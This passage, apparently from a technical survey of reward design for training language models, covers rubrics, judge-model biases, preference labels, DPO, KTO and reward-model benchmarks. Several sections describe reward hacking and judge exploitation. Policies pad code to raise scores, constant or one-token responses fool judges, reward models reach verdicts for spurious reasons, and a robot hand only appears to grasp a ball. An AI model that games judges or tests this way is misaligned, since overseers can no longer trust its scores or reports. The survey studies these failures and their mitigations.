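|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| One overall score | 23.9% |
| One overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement came from the reference answer. Adding it to the overall score raised the result by 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric without a reference did about as well as a reference without a rubric. The paper describes even its weakest rubric as significantly better than the reference-based score, but the difference in the table is 0.3 points.

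In a separate set of runs, weighting the rubric items did not improve the score. The full rubrics gave 37.2%. Removing the labels that marked items as essential, important or optional raised this to 38.8%, and removing the items about common pitfalls left the score unchanged. Keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. A broad list of criteria therefore seems to have helped more than a careful ranking of them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfall items were ineffective because it is hard for a model to predict another model's mistakes.

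HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, which favours a policy that has learned to satisfy that judge. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent test. Training with rubrics beat training with an overall score by at most 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

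Models can also write rubric items that go beyond what they know. One science prompt in the training data asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (presumably emulsifiers) affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol. The rubric has seven items, and only about a fifth of its weight concerns that fact. Another item repeats the misspelling and gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers work.

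### Rubric systems in 2026

Weng and colleagues use one model to write rubrics and another to score responses. Before training starts, GPT-5 writes a rubric from each prompt alone, and the same criteria apply to every response to that prompt. A smaller open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, then scores each response against the rubric. It also gives an overall score from 0 to 10 without the rubric, because scoring separate items can miss how the parts of a response fit together. The weight of this overall score falls as training proceeds.

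Together with the code checkers, this reward raised the average over five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points for four different policies. The largest single gain was in creative writing, where Qwen3-4B's score rose from 59.4 to 79.8. Rubrics also seem to help weaker judges more. On RewardBench 2, the full reward improved ranking accuracy from 66.3 to 78.1 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and from 80.0 to 85.1 for the stronger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Gunjal and colleagues similarly found that rubrics narrowed the gap between policies trained with small and large judges.

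Other systems vary how finely the judge grades. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* gives each item an integer score from 0 to 4. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead uses broader dimensions, each with a yes-or-no verdict, to try to reduce reward hacking.

Rubrics are open to hacking partly because most items reward the presence of something. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90.2% of the items in its own rubrics did so, while only 8.6% rewarded an absence, such as avoiding a dangerous recommendation. A policy can then gain points by adding material and will rarely lose any. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of items concern an absence, the same patterns of hacking appeared but were weaker.

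HealthBench assigns negative points to undesirable content. It adds up the points of all items that apply and divides the sum by the total positive points available. If the third item of the date-range rubric became a 2-point penalty for changing the caller's list, version A would score (4 + 2 − 2) / 8, or 0.50, instead of 0.60.

### Letting the judge operate the page

A rubric can cover only what the judge can observe. The Qwen team ran into this problem with frontend tasks, in which a coding agent builds the part of a website that users see and operate. Their first judge was static. It received the source code and screenshots and worked through a checklist averaging 25.9 items, of which 37.7% concerned function and 13.3% visual quality. As *The Verification Horizon* explains, screenshots of a freshly loaded page do not show whether a drop-down menu opens or what happens when a user submits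 a form with a missing date, so the judge has to infer this from the code.

The team then built a judge that operates the page:

1. A planning model receives the task, the checklist and a description of the page, and writes a complete list of actions such as clicks, scrolls and text to enter.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser, recording the screen and any changes in the page's state.
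3. The judge model grades frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

Writing all the actions at once takes less compute than choosing each one after seeing the result of the last, and it prevents errors from accumulating. But if a click opens an unexpected dialog, the remaining actions may miss their targets, and a working page could lose points.

When the Qwen team used both kinds of judge as rewards in reinforcement learning, the static judges led the policy to write more and more styling and script code, which raised its scores without a matching improvement in the pages. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The team attributes this to the interactive judge grading how the page behaves when it runs. Since this judge also receives the code, longer code may still inflate its grades to some extent.

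They also used the interactive judge as a filter. An intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus produced four candidates for each task, the judge selected which to keep, and the team fine-tuned the model on the selection. After fine-tuning, the model's score in an internal human evaluation of web development rose from 78 to 84, and its rating on QwenWebBench, an automated benchmark, rose from 1509 to 1545. A static judge used as a filter might have produced part of the same gain.

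### Scoring images of an agent

Vision-language models can score a robot in much the same way, from images of what it is doing. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde et al., 2023) uses CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into vectors and places matching pairs close together. The reward is the cosine similarity between the vector for the current image and the vector for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", so it is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction.

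With this reward alone, a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, with a 100% success rate. It managed "hands on hips" in 64% of attempts, and never learned to stand on one leg or cross its arms. One author judged success from recordings. The poses that worked required the largest public CLIP model. Realistic graphics also helped in a simple task in which a car must climb a hill, where training failed with the default line graphics and succeeded after the team added realistic textures.

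Each reward depends only on a single image. A photograph of a gripper holding a cup does not show how hard the gripper is squeezing or whether the arm knocked over a glass on the way. A video would show the glass being knocked over, but not the force of the grip.

### How judges go wrong

The frontend policy exploited judge models' preference for longer answers, one of their most common errors. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, measured this bias relative to human preferences, since people sometimes have good reason to choose the longer answer. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the HealthBench experiment, favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did, and LLaMA-3.3-70B by 9.9. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them about 2 points less than people did. The average bias across all judges was 4.7 points.

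Position bias arises when a judge compares two outputs and favours one because of where it appears in the prompt. When *PRIMEAPE* presented the same pairs in both orders and asked about overall quality, judges were consistent 70.3% of the time. They favoured whichever output came first in 16.4% of cases and whichever came second in 5.4%. A judge that scores one output at a time avoids this problem.

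Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. Comparing raw scores can't establish it, because a model may rate its own answers highly when they are good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) therefore compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give the same answer. Estimates of the size of self-preference vary. A table in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives 10–25% for self-preference, including preference for models of the same family, 10–20% for length bias and 5–15% for position bias, but it doesn't use a common definition of the percentages.

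A judge's bias changes a GRPO update only if it varies between rollouts in the same group. If the judge adds the same bonus to every rollout, GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean reward. Length and resemblance to the judge's own style vary between rollouts, so a policy can learn to increase either if the judge favors it.

In the most extreme errors, judge models reward outputs with no content at all. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) submitted one constant response, unrelated to any of the instructions, to benchmarks that use a judge model. It won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for length, and scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. That response was designed to cheat, but much simpler ones can work too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a single colon, or an opening such as "Solution" with nothing after it, could make strong judges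 report a match with the reference answer.

A policy can produce such an output by chance, and if no other rollout in the group passes, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as it would a lone correct answer. To reduce these errors, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends using mid-sized judges, being cautious about asking them to reason before the verdict, and leaving the question out of the judge's prompt where possible. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning judges on data that included such empty responses also made them much harder to fool.

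## Collecting preference labels

Rubrics and judge prompts require someone to state in advance what makes an output good. For the tone of a condolence letter or the charm of a short poem, that can be harder than choosing between two attempts. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models from human feedback, gives this as the reason to collect preference labels. People can often reliably tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

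Comparisons also avoid the problem that scores depend on how strict the labeller is. Suppose one labeller rates two versions of the date-range function 4 and 3 out of 5, and a stricter labeller rates them 3 and 2. Their scores conflict, but both prefer the first version. Asking only which version is better removes the difference in strictness, but it also discards information about absolute quality. According to Lambert, almost all developers train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary data.

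### Designing a labelling scheme

Labellers may be crowd workers, contractors from a data vendor, experts in a field, users of a product, or judge models. Crowd workers are easier to recruit than experts but less likely to notice errors such as a wrong drug dose. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000 and says buyers throw away much of the first batches while they settle on goals and methods.

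The interface limits what a label can express. For early versions of Claude, Anthropic used an 8-point scale from a strong preference for one output to a strong preference for the other, with no middle option. Other interfaces allow a tie. Forcing a choice yields more usable pairs, but when the outputs are nearly identical, the choices are close to random. Most training methods reduce each label to "chosen" and "rejected", which discards the strength of the preference.

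Labellers can rank more than two outputs at once. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs. But the pairs are not independent, because a labeller who misreads one output can get all eight of its comparisons wrong.

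The instructions given to labellers define "better" when criteria conflict, for example when a helpful answer contains a small factual error. OpenAI published its InstructGPT instructions, which cover many such conflicts, but laboratories usually keep theirs private. Lambert therefore calls the path from written specification to labels to model behaviour largely unaudited.

The developer must also choose which outputs to compare. Usually both come from the model before reinforcement learning starts, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) describes. The labels then provide little information about the unusual outputs that the policy may produce later, which is one reason to collect labels in repeated rounds. An algorithm can also select the pairs whose labels are likely to be most informative.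 Some tasks don't need a labeller. For example, a developer can prompt a model once with the instruction "respond in all lowercase" and once without it, check the two outputs with code, and record the one that obeys as preferred.

### How often labellers agree

Ouyang and colleagues found that the labellers who produced their training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, while a separate group of labellers agreed among themselves on 77.3%. Agreement can be lower between people from different groups. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers agreed only about 63% of the time.

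Labellers choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so these agreement rates are less impressive than they look. If 75% of labellers prefer output A to output B, two labellers picked at random agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. Agreement of 73% corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16 if every pair is equally hard. Even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would then mispredict an individual labeller's choice about 16% of the time.

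The treatment of ties also changes the agreement rate. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared human experts' votes on answers to open-ended questions. Pairs of experts agreed 81% of the time with ties excluded, but only 63% with ties included. An agreement rate is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the number of options and the rule for ties.

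### Labels from models

Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time excluding ties and 66% including them, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. A judge that always sided with the majority would also agree with individual experts more often than they agree among themselves, even where the majority was wrong, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4 judged better than the experts.

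Training results give more direct evidence. In *RLAIF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one summarisation policy on human labels and another on labels from a language model. Human evaluators preferred the human-label policy to an ordinary fine-tuned model in 73% of comparisons, and preferred the AI-label policy to the same model in 71%. When the evaluators compared the two policies directly, neither had an advantage.

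Summarisation is a favourable case, since the judge has the full source text. The main difference between human and AI labels is probably how their errors are distributed. If a thousand labellers each misread a few outputs in their own way, the mistakes partly cancel. A single judge model with a bias towards long answers applies it to every label, so collecting more labels from that judge won't remove it. Human labellers also share some biases, such as a liking for flattery. Asking the judge about each pair in both orders reduces position bias but not length bias.

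*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to images in robotics. Given a written goal, such as "open the drawer", and two camera images from the robot's attempts, a vision-language model describes how well each image meets the goal, then chooses between them or reports no difference. The system drops the pairs without a preference and fits a reward network to the rest, while the robot keeps practising and supplying new images. On seven simulated tasks, including folding cloth and straightening a rope, this outperformed earlier methods that used CLIP or similar models to score each image directly.

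Comparison is easier for the vision-language model than scoring because it doesn't require choosing between 0.4 and 0.6 for a half-open drawer. But the labels still depend on single images, so they miss the same things as the CLIP rewards.

### From preferences to rewards

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects comparisons with numerical rewards. It assumes that every output has a reward r, and that the gap between two rewards determines how often labellers prefer one output to the other:

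P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%. The reward gap for any other probability is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 75% preference means a gap of ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1. A 90% preference has odds of 9 to 1, which means a gap of about 2.2.

Developers can check the Bradley-Terry model's predictions against labellers' choices. If 75% of labellers prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the model assigns a reward gap of about 1.1 to each pair. The gap between A and C is then about 2.2, so 90% should prefer A to C. Real preferences may not fit this pattern, because some labellers may choose A over B for its brevity and B over C for its accuracy, then hesitate between A and C.

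The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the predicted labels. For example, rewards of 1.1 and 0 predict the same labels as 101.1 and 100. A reward of 5 on one prompt therefore doesn't indicate a better output than a reward of 2 on another, and no reward level marks an output as acceptable. GRPO cancels these constants, but they matter to anyone who discards outputs below a fixed reward threshold.

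If every labeller prefers A to B, a larger gap between the rewards for A and B always fits the data better, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Developers therefore penalise large rewards or stop the fitting early.

### What labels can identify

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much of the true reward unlimited labels could reveal for an agent that moves through a series of states. They call a reward partially identifiable if several different rewards fit the same data equally well.

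Unlimited preference labels determine the reward of every step that can occur if labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and compare fragments of any length, including single steps. If labellers compare only complete attempts, the labels do not determine how the reward is divided among the steps. Moving reward from one step to another does not affect the comparisons as long as the totals of all attempts change by the same amount. For example, a label comparing two finished patches does not show which edit deserved the credit.

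Noise-free labels are less informative than noisy ones. Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug (outcome A), leave it alone and report it honestly (B), or break the repository (C). A perfectly consistent labeller always prefers A to B and B to C. Rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit these labels, but so do rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0. If the agent must choose between an honest report and a risky edit that gives A or C with equal probability, the edit is worth 0.5 on average under both sets, so the first set favours the report and the second favours the edit.

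If labellers' mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, their frequency indicates how much two outcomes differ in value, because labellers mix up outcomes of similar value more often. If labellers disagree for another reason, the inferred differences are wrong. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely fit such models and that their results assume unlimited data.

However many preference labels developers collect, the labels don't constrain the reward for anything that couldn't happen in the environment they came from. If labellers compare the work of an agent without internet access, the data doesn't determine the reward for copying a solution from the internet. When the agent later gets access, the learned reward for copying depends on how the reward model happens to generalise.

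A labeller can also be wrong about what happened. In an early experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video rewarded it when it was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes assigning such feedback to the behaviour the evaluator believed had occurred. If a developer knows that the evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, the positive label shows that grasping is good.

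In Lang and Forré's model, each attempt has features, such as "the ball is in the hand". The attempt's value is calculated by multiplying the strength of each feature by how much the evaluator likes it, then adding the results. Feedback is calculated the same way, but with the strengths the evaluator believes the features have. If evaluators never suspect that an agent edited its tests, that feature has strength zero in everything they judge, so their feedback contains no information about how much they would mind. The ambiguity disappears if the combinations of feature strengths that evaluators believe in linearly span all those that can occur. The proposal is theoretical and requires a model of what evaluators believe, which no one has in full, though Lang and Forré suggest that foundation models could supply an approximation.

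### When labellers want different things

Suppose 60% of people prefer output A by 1 unit of benefit and 40% prefer output B by 10. The majority label is A, and the Bradley-Terry gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.4, in A's favour. But B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 units on average. If instead the 60% prefer A by 10 units and the 40% prefer B by 1, the labels are the same, but A is better by 5.6 units on average.

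*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the training data. Its example is a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training on their labels teaches the chatbot to leave it out. The students who need the grant lose much more from this than the majority gains.

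Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels. Comparisons do recover the order if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every output. The Pell Grant case violates this condition because opinions vary far more about the grant than about other advice. However, giving strong preferences less weight is not always a fault. They point out that a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

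When labellers compare all pairs equally often, Bradley-Terry fitting ranks outputs in the same order as Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average rate of winning against the others. Suppose 60% of labellers rank three outputs A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Output A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. Output B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward although most labellers prefer A. Without C, A would come first. The majority could also get A to the top by falsely ranking C above B, which would cut B's average to 40%. Labellers can therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

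To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of possible rewards to each output instead of a single number. They tested this on Anthropic's labels, half of which record the more helpful response and half the more harmless one. The training data doesn't show which question a labeller answered, so the question is hidden context. They measured how often each fitted reward scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

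| Labels and method | Prefers the harmful response | Matches helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single reward | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single reward | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, range of rewards, average used | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, range of rewards, low end used | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from scoring each response near the bottom of its range, which penalises responses that are good under one question and bad under the other. Fitting a range did not help by itself. This cautious scoring lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points compared with a single reward. It also wouldn't help the Pell Grant applicants, since it gives a low score to a response that divides opinion, even when a minority badly needs it.

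Later methods try to model differences between people directly. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, infers a profile from a few of a user's labels and adjusts the reward to match. In MaxMin-RLHF, from the same year, Chakraborty and colleagues fit separate rewards to groups with different preferences and train the policy to raise the reward of the worst-off group. Personal profiles require data that links each label to a user. Comparing benefits across groups is harder still, because it requires a common scale that comparisons within each group do not provide. A 2024 position paper that Lambert co-wrote argues that social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, should guide how differing preferences are handled. The theory can't supply a perfect rule, because Arrow's theorem of 1950 shows that no way of combining rankings can meet a few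 basic fairness conditions at once.

### Learning from labels without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. It starts from the standard training objective, in which the policy seeks reward but pays a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from a reference model. Mathematicians can write down the best policy for this objective, and solving for the reward gives:

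r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y the output, π the best policy and π_ref the reference model. The term Z(x) is difficult to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it disappears from the Bradley-Terry gap like any other constant. DPO puts the policy being trained in the place of π and adjusts it until the predicted preferences fit the labels. For each pair it minimises:

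loss = −ln σ( β ln [π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β ln [π(B) / π_ref(B)] )

A is the preferred output, and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). With β = 0.1, matching a 75% preference requires the probability of A relative to B to grow by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If A is 200 tokens long, each of its tokens needs to become only about 5.6% more likely.

Training a model directly on preference labels saves compute because no one has to fit a reward model, run it during training or generate new outputs. But the loss depends only on how likely the preferred output is relative to the rejected one. The preferred output's probability can halve and the loss will still fall, as long as the rejected output's probability drops by a larger factor. The lost probability then moves to outputs that no labeller has compared.

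DPO also prevents engineers from testing the reward before they train the policy. With a separate reward model, they can submit fifty faulty date-range functions, check the scores, and fix the labels if any of them score too high. Under DPO, the reward exists only as a ratio between the policy and the reference, so they can't run this test until training has changed the policy. DPO provides no separate score to add to a test result, monitor as the policy produces new kinds of output, or reuse for another policy. A reward network is also hard to interpret, but engineers can test and replace it separately from the policy.

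### Labels from real use

Users of a coding assistant constantly judge its work, though rarely with explicit labels. They write "revert it", rephrase a request, or move on to the next task. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team collected 125,528 trajectories from senior engineers at its own company. Each trajectory is a whole conversation, divided into rounds of one user message and the assistant's response. A judge model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, used each user message to label the user's verdict on the previous round as positive, negative or neutral.

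Excluding the opening messages, which describe the task, 76.6% of rounds were neutral, 20.0% were negative (roughly 82,000) and 3.5% were positive (roughly 14,000). Engineers seldom praise an assistant that works, so a neutral round may well follow good work. The team had also told the judge to choose neutral when in doubt. Execution errors accounted for 56.6% of the negative rounds, and misunderstandings for 21.1%.

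An AI judge assigned these labels of human opinions, and the evidence for their accuracy is partly circular. On average, 60.8% of the rounds in failed conversations were negative, compared with 7.6% in successful ones. The team presents this difference as a cross-check, but the same judge also determined which conversations had failed. The judge separately recorded whether each user's evaluation was reasonable, so that a complaint about correct work could stay negative and still be filtered out of training. It rated 98.9% of the evaluations reasonable.

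Most of these labels apply to a single output rather than a comparison of two. Only 9,253 cases formed a natural pair, in which a user rejected one attempt and accepted a correction. The team therefore adapted Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single good or bad labels. Like DPO, KTO uses the change in an output's probability relative to a reference model as an implicit reward. Training raises this reward for outputs that users approved, lowers it for those they rejected, and teaches the model to imitate the neutral ones.

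This approach solved 59.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for a model that imitated all responses regardless of feedback. On an internal engineering benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Discarding the rejected responses instead lowered the imitation model's average score over three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because a response that annoyed the user still contains a lot of competent work.

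The Qwen team chose not to fit a reward model to this feedback. They argue that user intent is too varied for a fixed network to capture, and that a stronger policy would exploit the network's errors. Their experiments do not test this argument, because they compare KTO only with two forms of imitation, not with a policy trained on a reward model.

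## Training a reward model

Despite objections like the Qwen team's, many developers still fit a reward model to their preference labels and let the network score new outputs.

### From labelled pairs to a scorer

Developers usually start with a language model that already follows instructions. They replace the layer that predicts the next token with a scalar head, a small layer that turns the network's internal representation of a prompt and output into a single number. For each labelled pair, training minimises:

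loss = −ln σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the preferred and the rejected output, and σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. Suppose the network scores two versions of the date-range function at 1.3 and −0.4. With a gap of 1.7, the model predicts that 85% of labellers prefer the first version. If the labeller preferred the first version, the loss is 0.17. If the labeller preferred the second, the loss is 1.87, and the gradient with respect to the gap is about five and a half times as large. The whole procedure has four steps.

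1. The developer sets aside some of the labelled pairs, making sure that no prompt appears on both sides of the split.
2. Training minimises the loss on the remaining pairs.
3. The developer measures held-out accuracy, the share of the set-aside pairs in which the preferred output gets the higher score. Because labellers disagree with each other, even a very good reward model will fall well short of 100%.
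4. The developer freezes the network. During reinforcement learning it receives each rollout with its prompt, and its score becomes the reward.

Developers usually trained reward models for one pass over the labels to avoid overfitting, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that eight of the eighteen best reward models they trained had used two passes. The starting network also mattered. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B judged mathematics better than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. One collection of labels helped most with safety and another with factual accuracy, and combining them gave a better average score than either alone.

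### Scalar, generative and process reward models

A reward model with a scalar head needs relatively little compute because it processes the output in a single pass and generates no text. But it gives no reason for its score. If the longer answer was preferred in most of the labelled pairs, the model may have learned to measure length, and a reader couldn't tell this from a score of 1.3.

A generative reward model writes an analysis before it gives a verdict, usually on two outputs at once. It resembles a prompted judge model, except that developers train it on labelled pairs, often by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the label. Each verdict takes far more compute than a scalar score because the model may write a page of reasoning.

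A reward model can reach the right verdict through wrong reasoning, which *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls spurious correctness. In the paper's example, a user who froze during a presentation receives one comforting reply and one clinical lecture. The reward model correctly picks the comforting reply, but it does so because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write bullet points instead of comforting the user.

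Training a reward model on verdicts alone can increase the share of its correct verdicts that have unsound reasons. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, this training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised that share from 40.0% to 46.9%. Lai and colleagues then gave the reward only when the verdict was correct and a second model judged that the analysis matched a reference explanation. Accuracy reached 76.3%, and the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons fell to 29.2%.

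A process reward model scores each step of a solution. If a ten-step proof goes wrong at step four, the model should score the first three steps highly and the fourth poorly, which locates the mistake for the training algorithm. Labelling every step takes more work than labelling a whole solution. A person can mark each step, or a program can estimate a step's value by sampling several continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. With eight continuations per step, labelling one ten-step solution takes 80 further generations. The method also needs steps that can be right or wrong separately, so it suits mathematics but mostly doesn't suit something like a condolence letter. Training can fail when the policy learns to produce highly rated intermediate steps instead of finished solutions, which Zhang and colleagues link to adding up the step scores.

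### How Step 3.5 Flash uses one

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer StepFun on a 196-billion-parameter open model, describes a generative reward model used in a large training run. Programs and model-based verifiers handle tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, the reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response and outputs its confidence that the response would win. StepFun converts this confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate and uses that as the reward.

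The fixed reference saves a lot of computation. StepFun sampled eight responses to each of 512 prompts at a time. Comparing all eight with each other would take 28 verdicts per prompt, or 14,336 for all 512, whereas comparing each with the reference takes 4,096. But win rates bunch together once the policy easily beats the reference. Responses that lead the reference by 3 and 4 points on the Bradley-Terry scale get rewards of 0.95 and 0.98, a difference of 0.03, whereas a one-point difference near the reference's level would change the reward by about 0.23.

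StepFun built its reward model from its fine-tuned language model and trained it with the same log-sigmoid loss that scalar models use. The confidence score includes a penalty for length. Responses with invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get zero reward. A second verifier, MetaRM, lowers the reward model's training reward when that model reaches a correct preference through flawed reasoning. In an internal comparison over 200 training steps, adding MetaRM improved the policy by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. Several members of the R-Align team work at StepFun, so the two results are not independent.

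### Benchmarks for reward models

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the usual format, a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, so random guessing scores 50%. Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unseen questions from real users. Most prompts come with one right response and three wrong ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. The prompts in *RewardBench 2* cover six domains: factual accuracy, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. A tie question, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, has several right answers. A good reward model scores all of them above every wrong answer and doesn't strongly favour one right answer over another.

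Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The best model in Malik and colleagues' results was an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, which scored 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5%. The Skywork model scored 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. A short program can often check without error whether a response follows such instructions.

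*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced another common benchmark, PPE, with 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses. Part of it measures agreement with human preferences. Lai and colleagues tested models from late 2025 on both benchmarks, along with the soundness of their reasons:

| Model | RewardBench 2, in pairs | PPE, human preferences | Correct RewardBench 2 verdicts with an unsound reason |
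|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, chat version | 93.4% | 66.6% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 93.1% | 68.7% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.0% | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 91.9% | 66.8% | 18.9% |
| RRM-32B, a trained generative reward model | 88.5% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 65.2% | 20.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and also judged whether the other models' reasons matched them, so its 1.7% means little. The RewardBench 2 scores can't be compared with those in Malik and colleagues' table, because Lai and colleagues split each question into three pairs and left out the ties. A model that gets 92% of pairs right would get all three pairs of a question right only 78% of the time if its errors were independent.

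Other benchmarks test narrower properties. RM-Bench, according to Wu, measures whether a reward model's scores respond to subtle changes in content but not to changes in style. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures calibration. When a well-calibrated reward model gives its first choice a 90% chance of being best, that choice is best about 90% of the time. Well-calibrated models on RewardBench 2 also tended to be accurate, but there were enough exceptions that measuring one property doesn't replace measuring the other.

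### Does accuracy predict the trained policy?

Benchmark accuracy predicts results well when developers use the reward model only to choose among finished outputs. Malik and colleagues tested this method, called best-of-N sampling, by generating 16 responses per prompt with one language model and having each of 113 reward models pick the best one. Across the reward models, the RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the chosen responses on seven tests.

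The relationship was much weaker in reinforcement learning. The team used PPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 different reward models. The policy's average test score started at 54.1. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO had reached on the same preference data. Some of the top-scoring reward models barely helped, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the model.

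Lai and colleagues trained copies of the same policy using rewards from Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two models with nearly equal benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but while the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Across all the reward models tested, accuracy on three benchmarks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. A stricter score, which counts a verdict only if its reason is also sound, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. But much of this difference comes from the RRM-32B run. Recalculating from the published averages of the other six models gives 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Six models from one family are too few for a firm conclusion, but accuracy seems tolerably good for ranking ordinary reward models and inadequate for detecting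 one that will ruin the policy.

Benchmark designers have tried to improve the prediction by testing reward models on tasks closer to their intended use. For counselling dialogues, *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, against 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The difference is small, and those results were measured by similarity to reference replies. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether rewards fit individual users, reports a correlation of 0.37 with PPO results. That is still low, though higher than the 0.03 and 0.14 of two earlier personalised benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that, among the best reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training.

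### What accuracy leaves out

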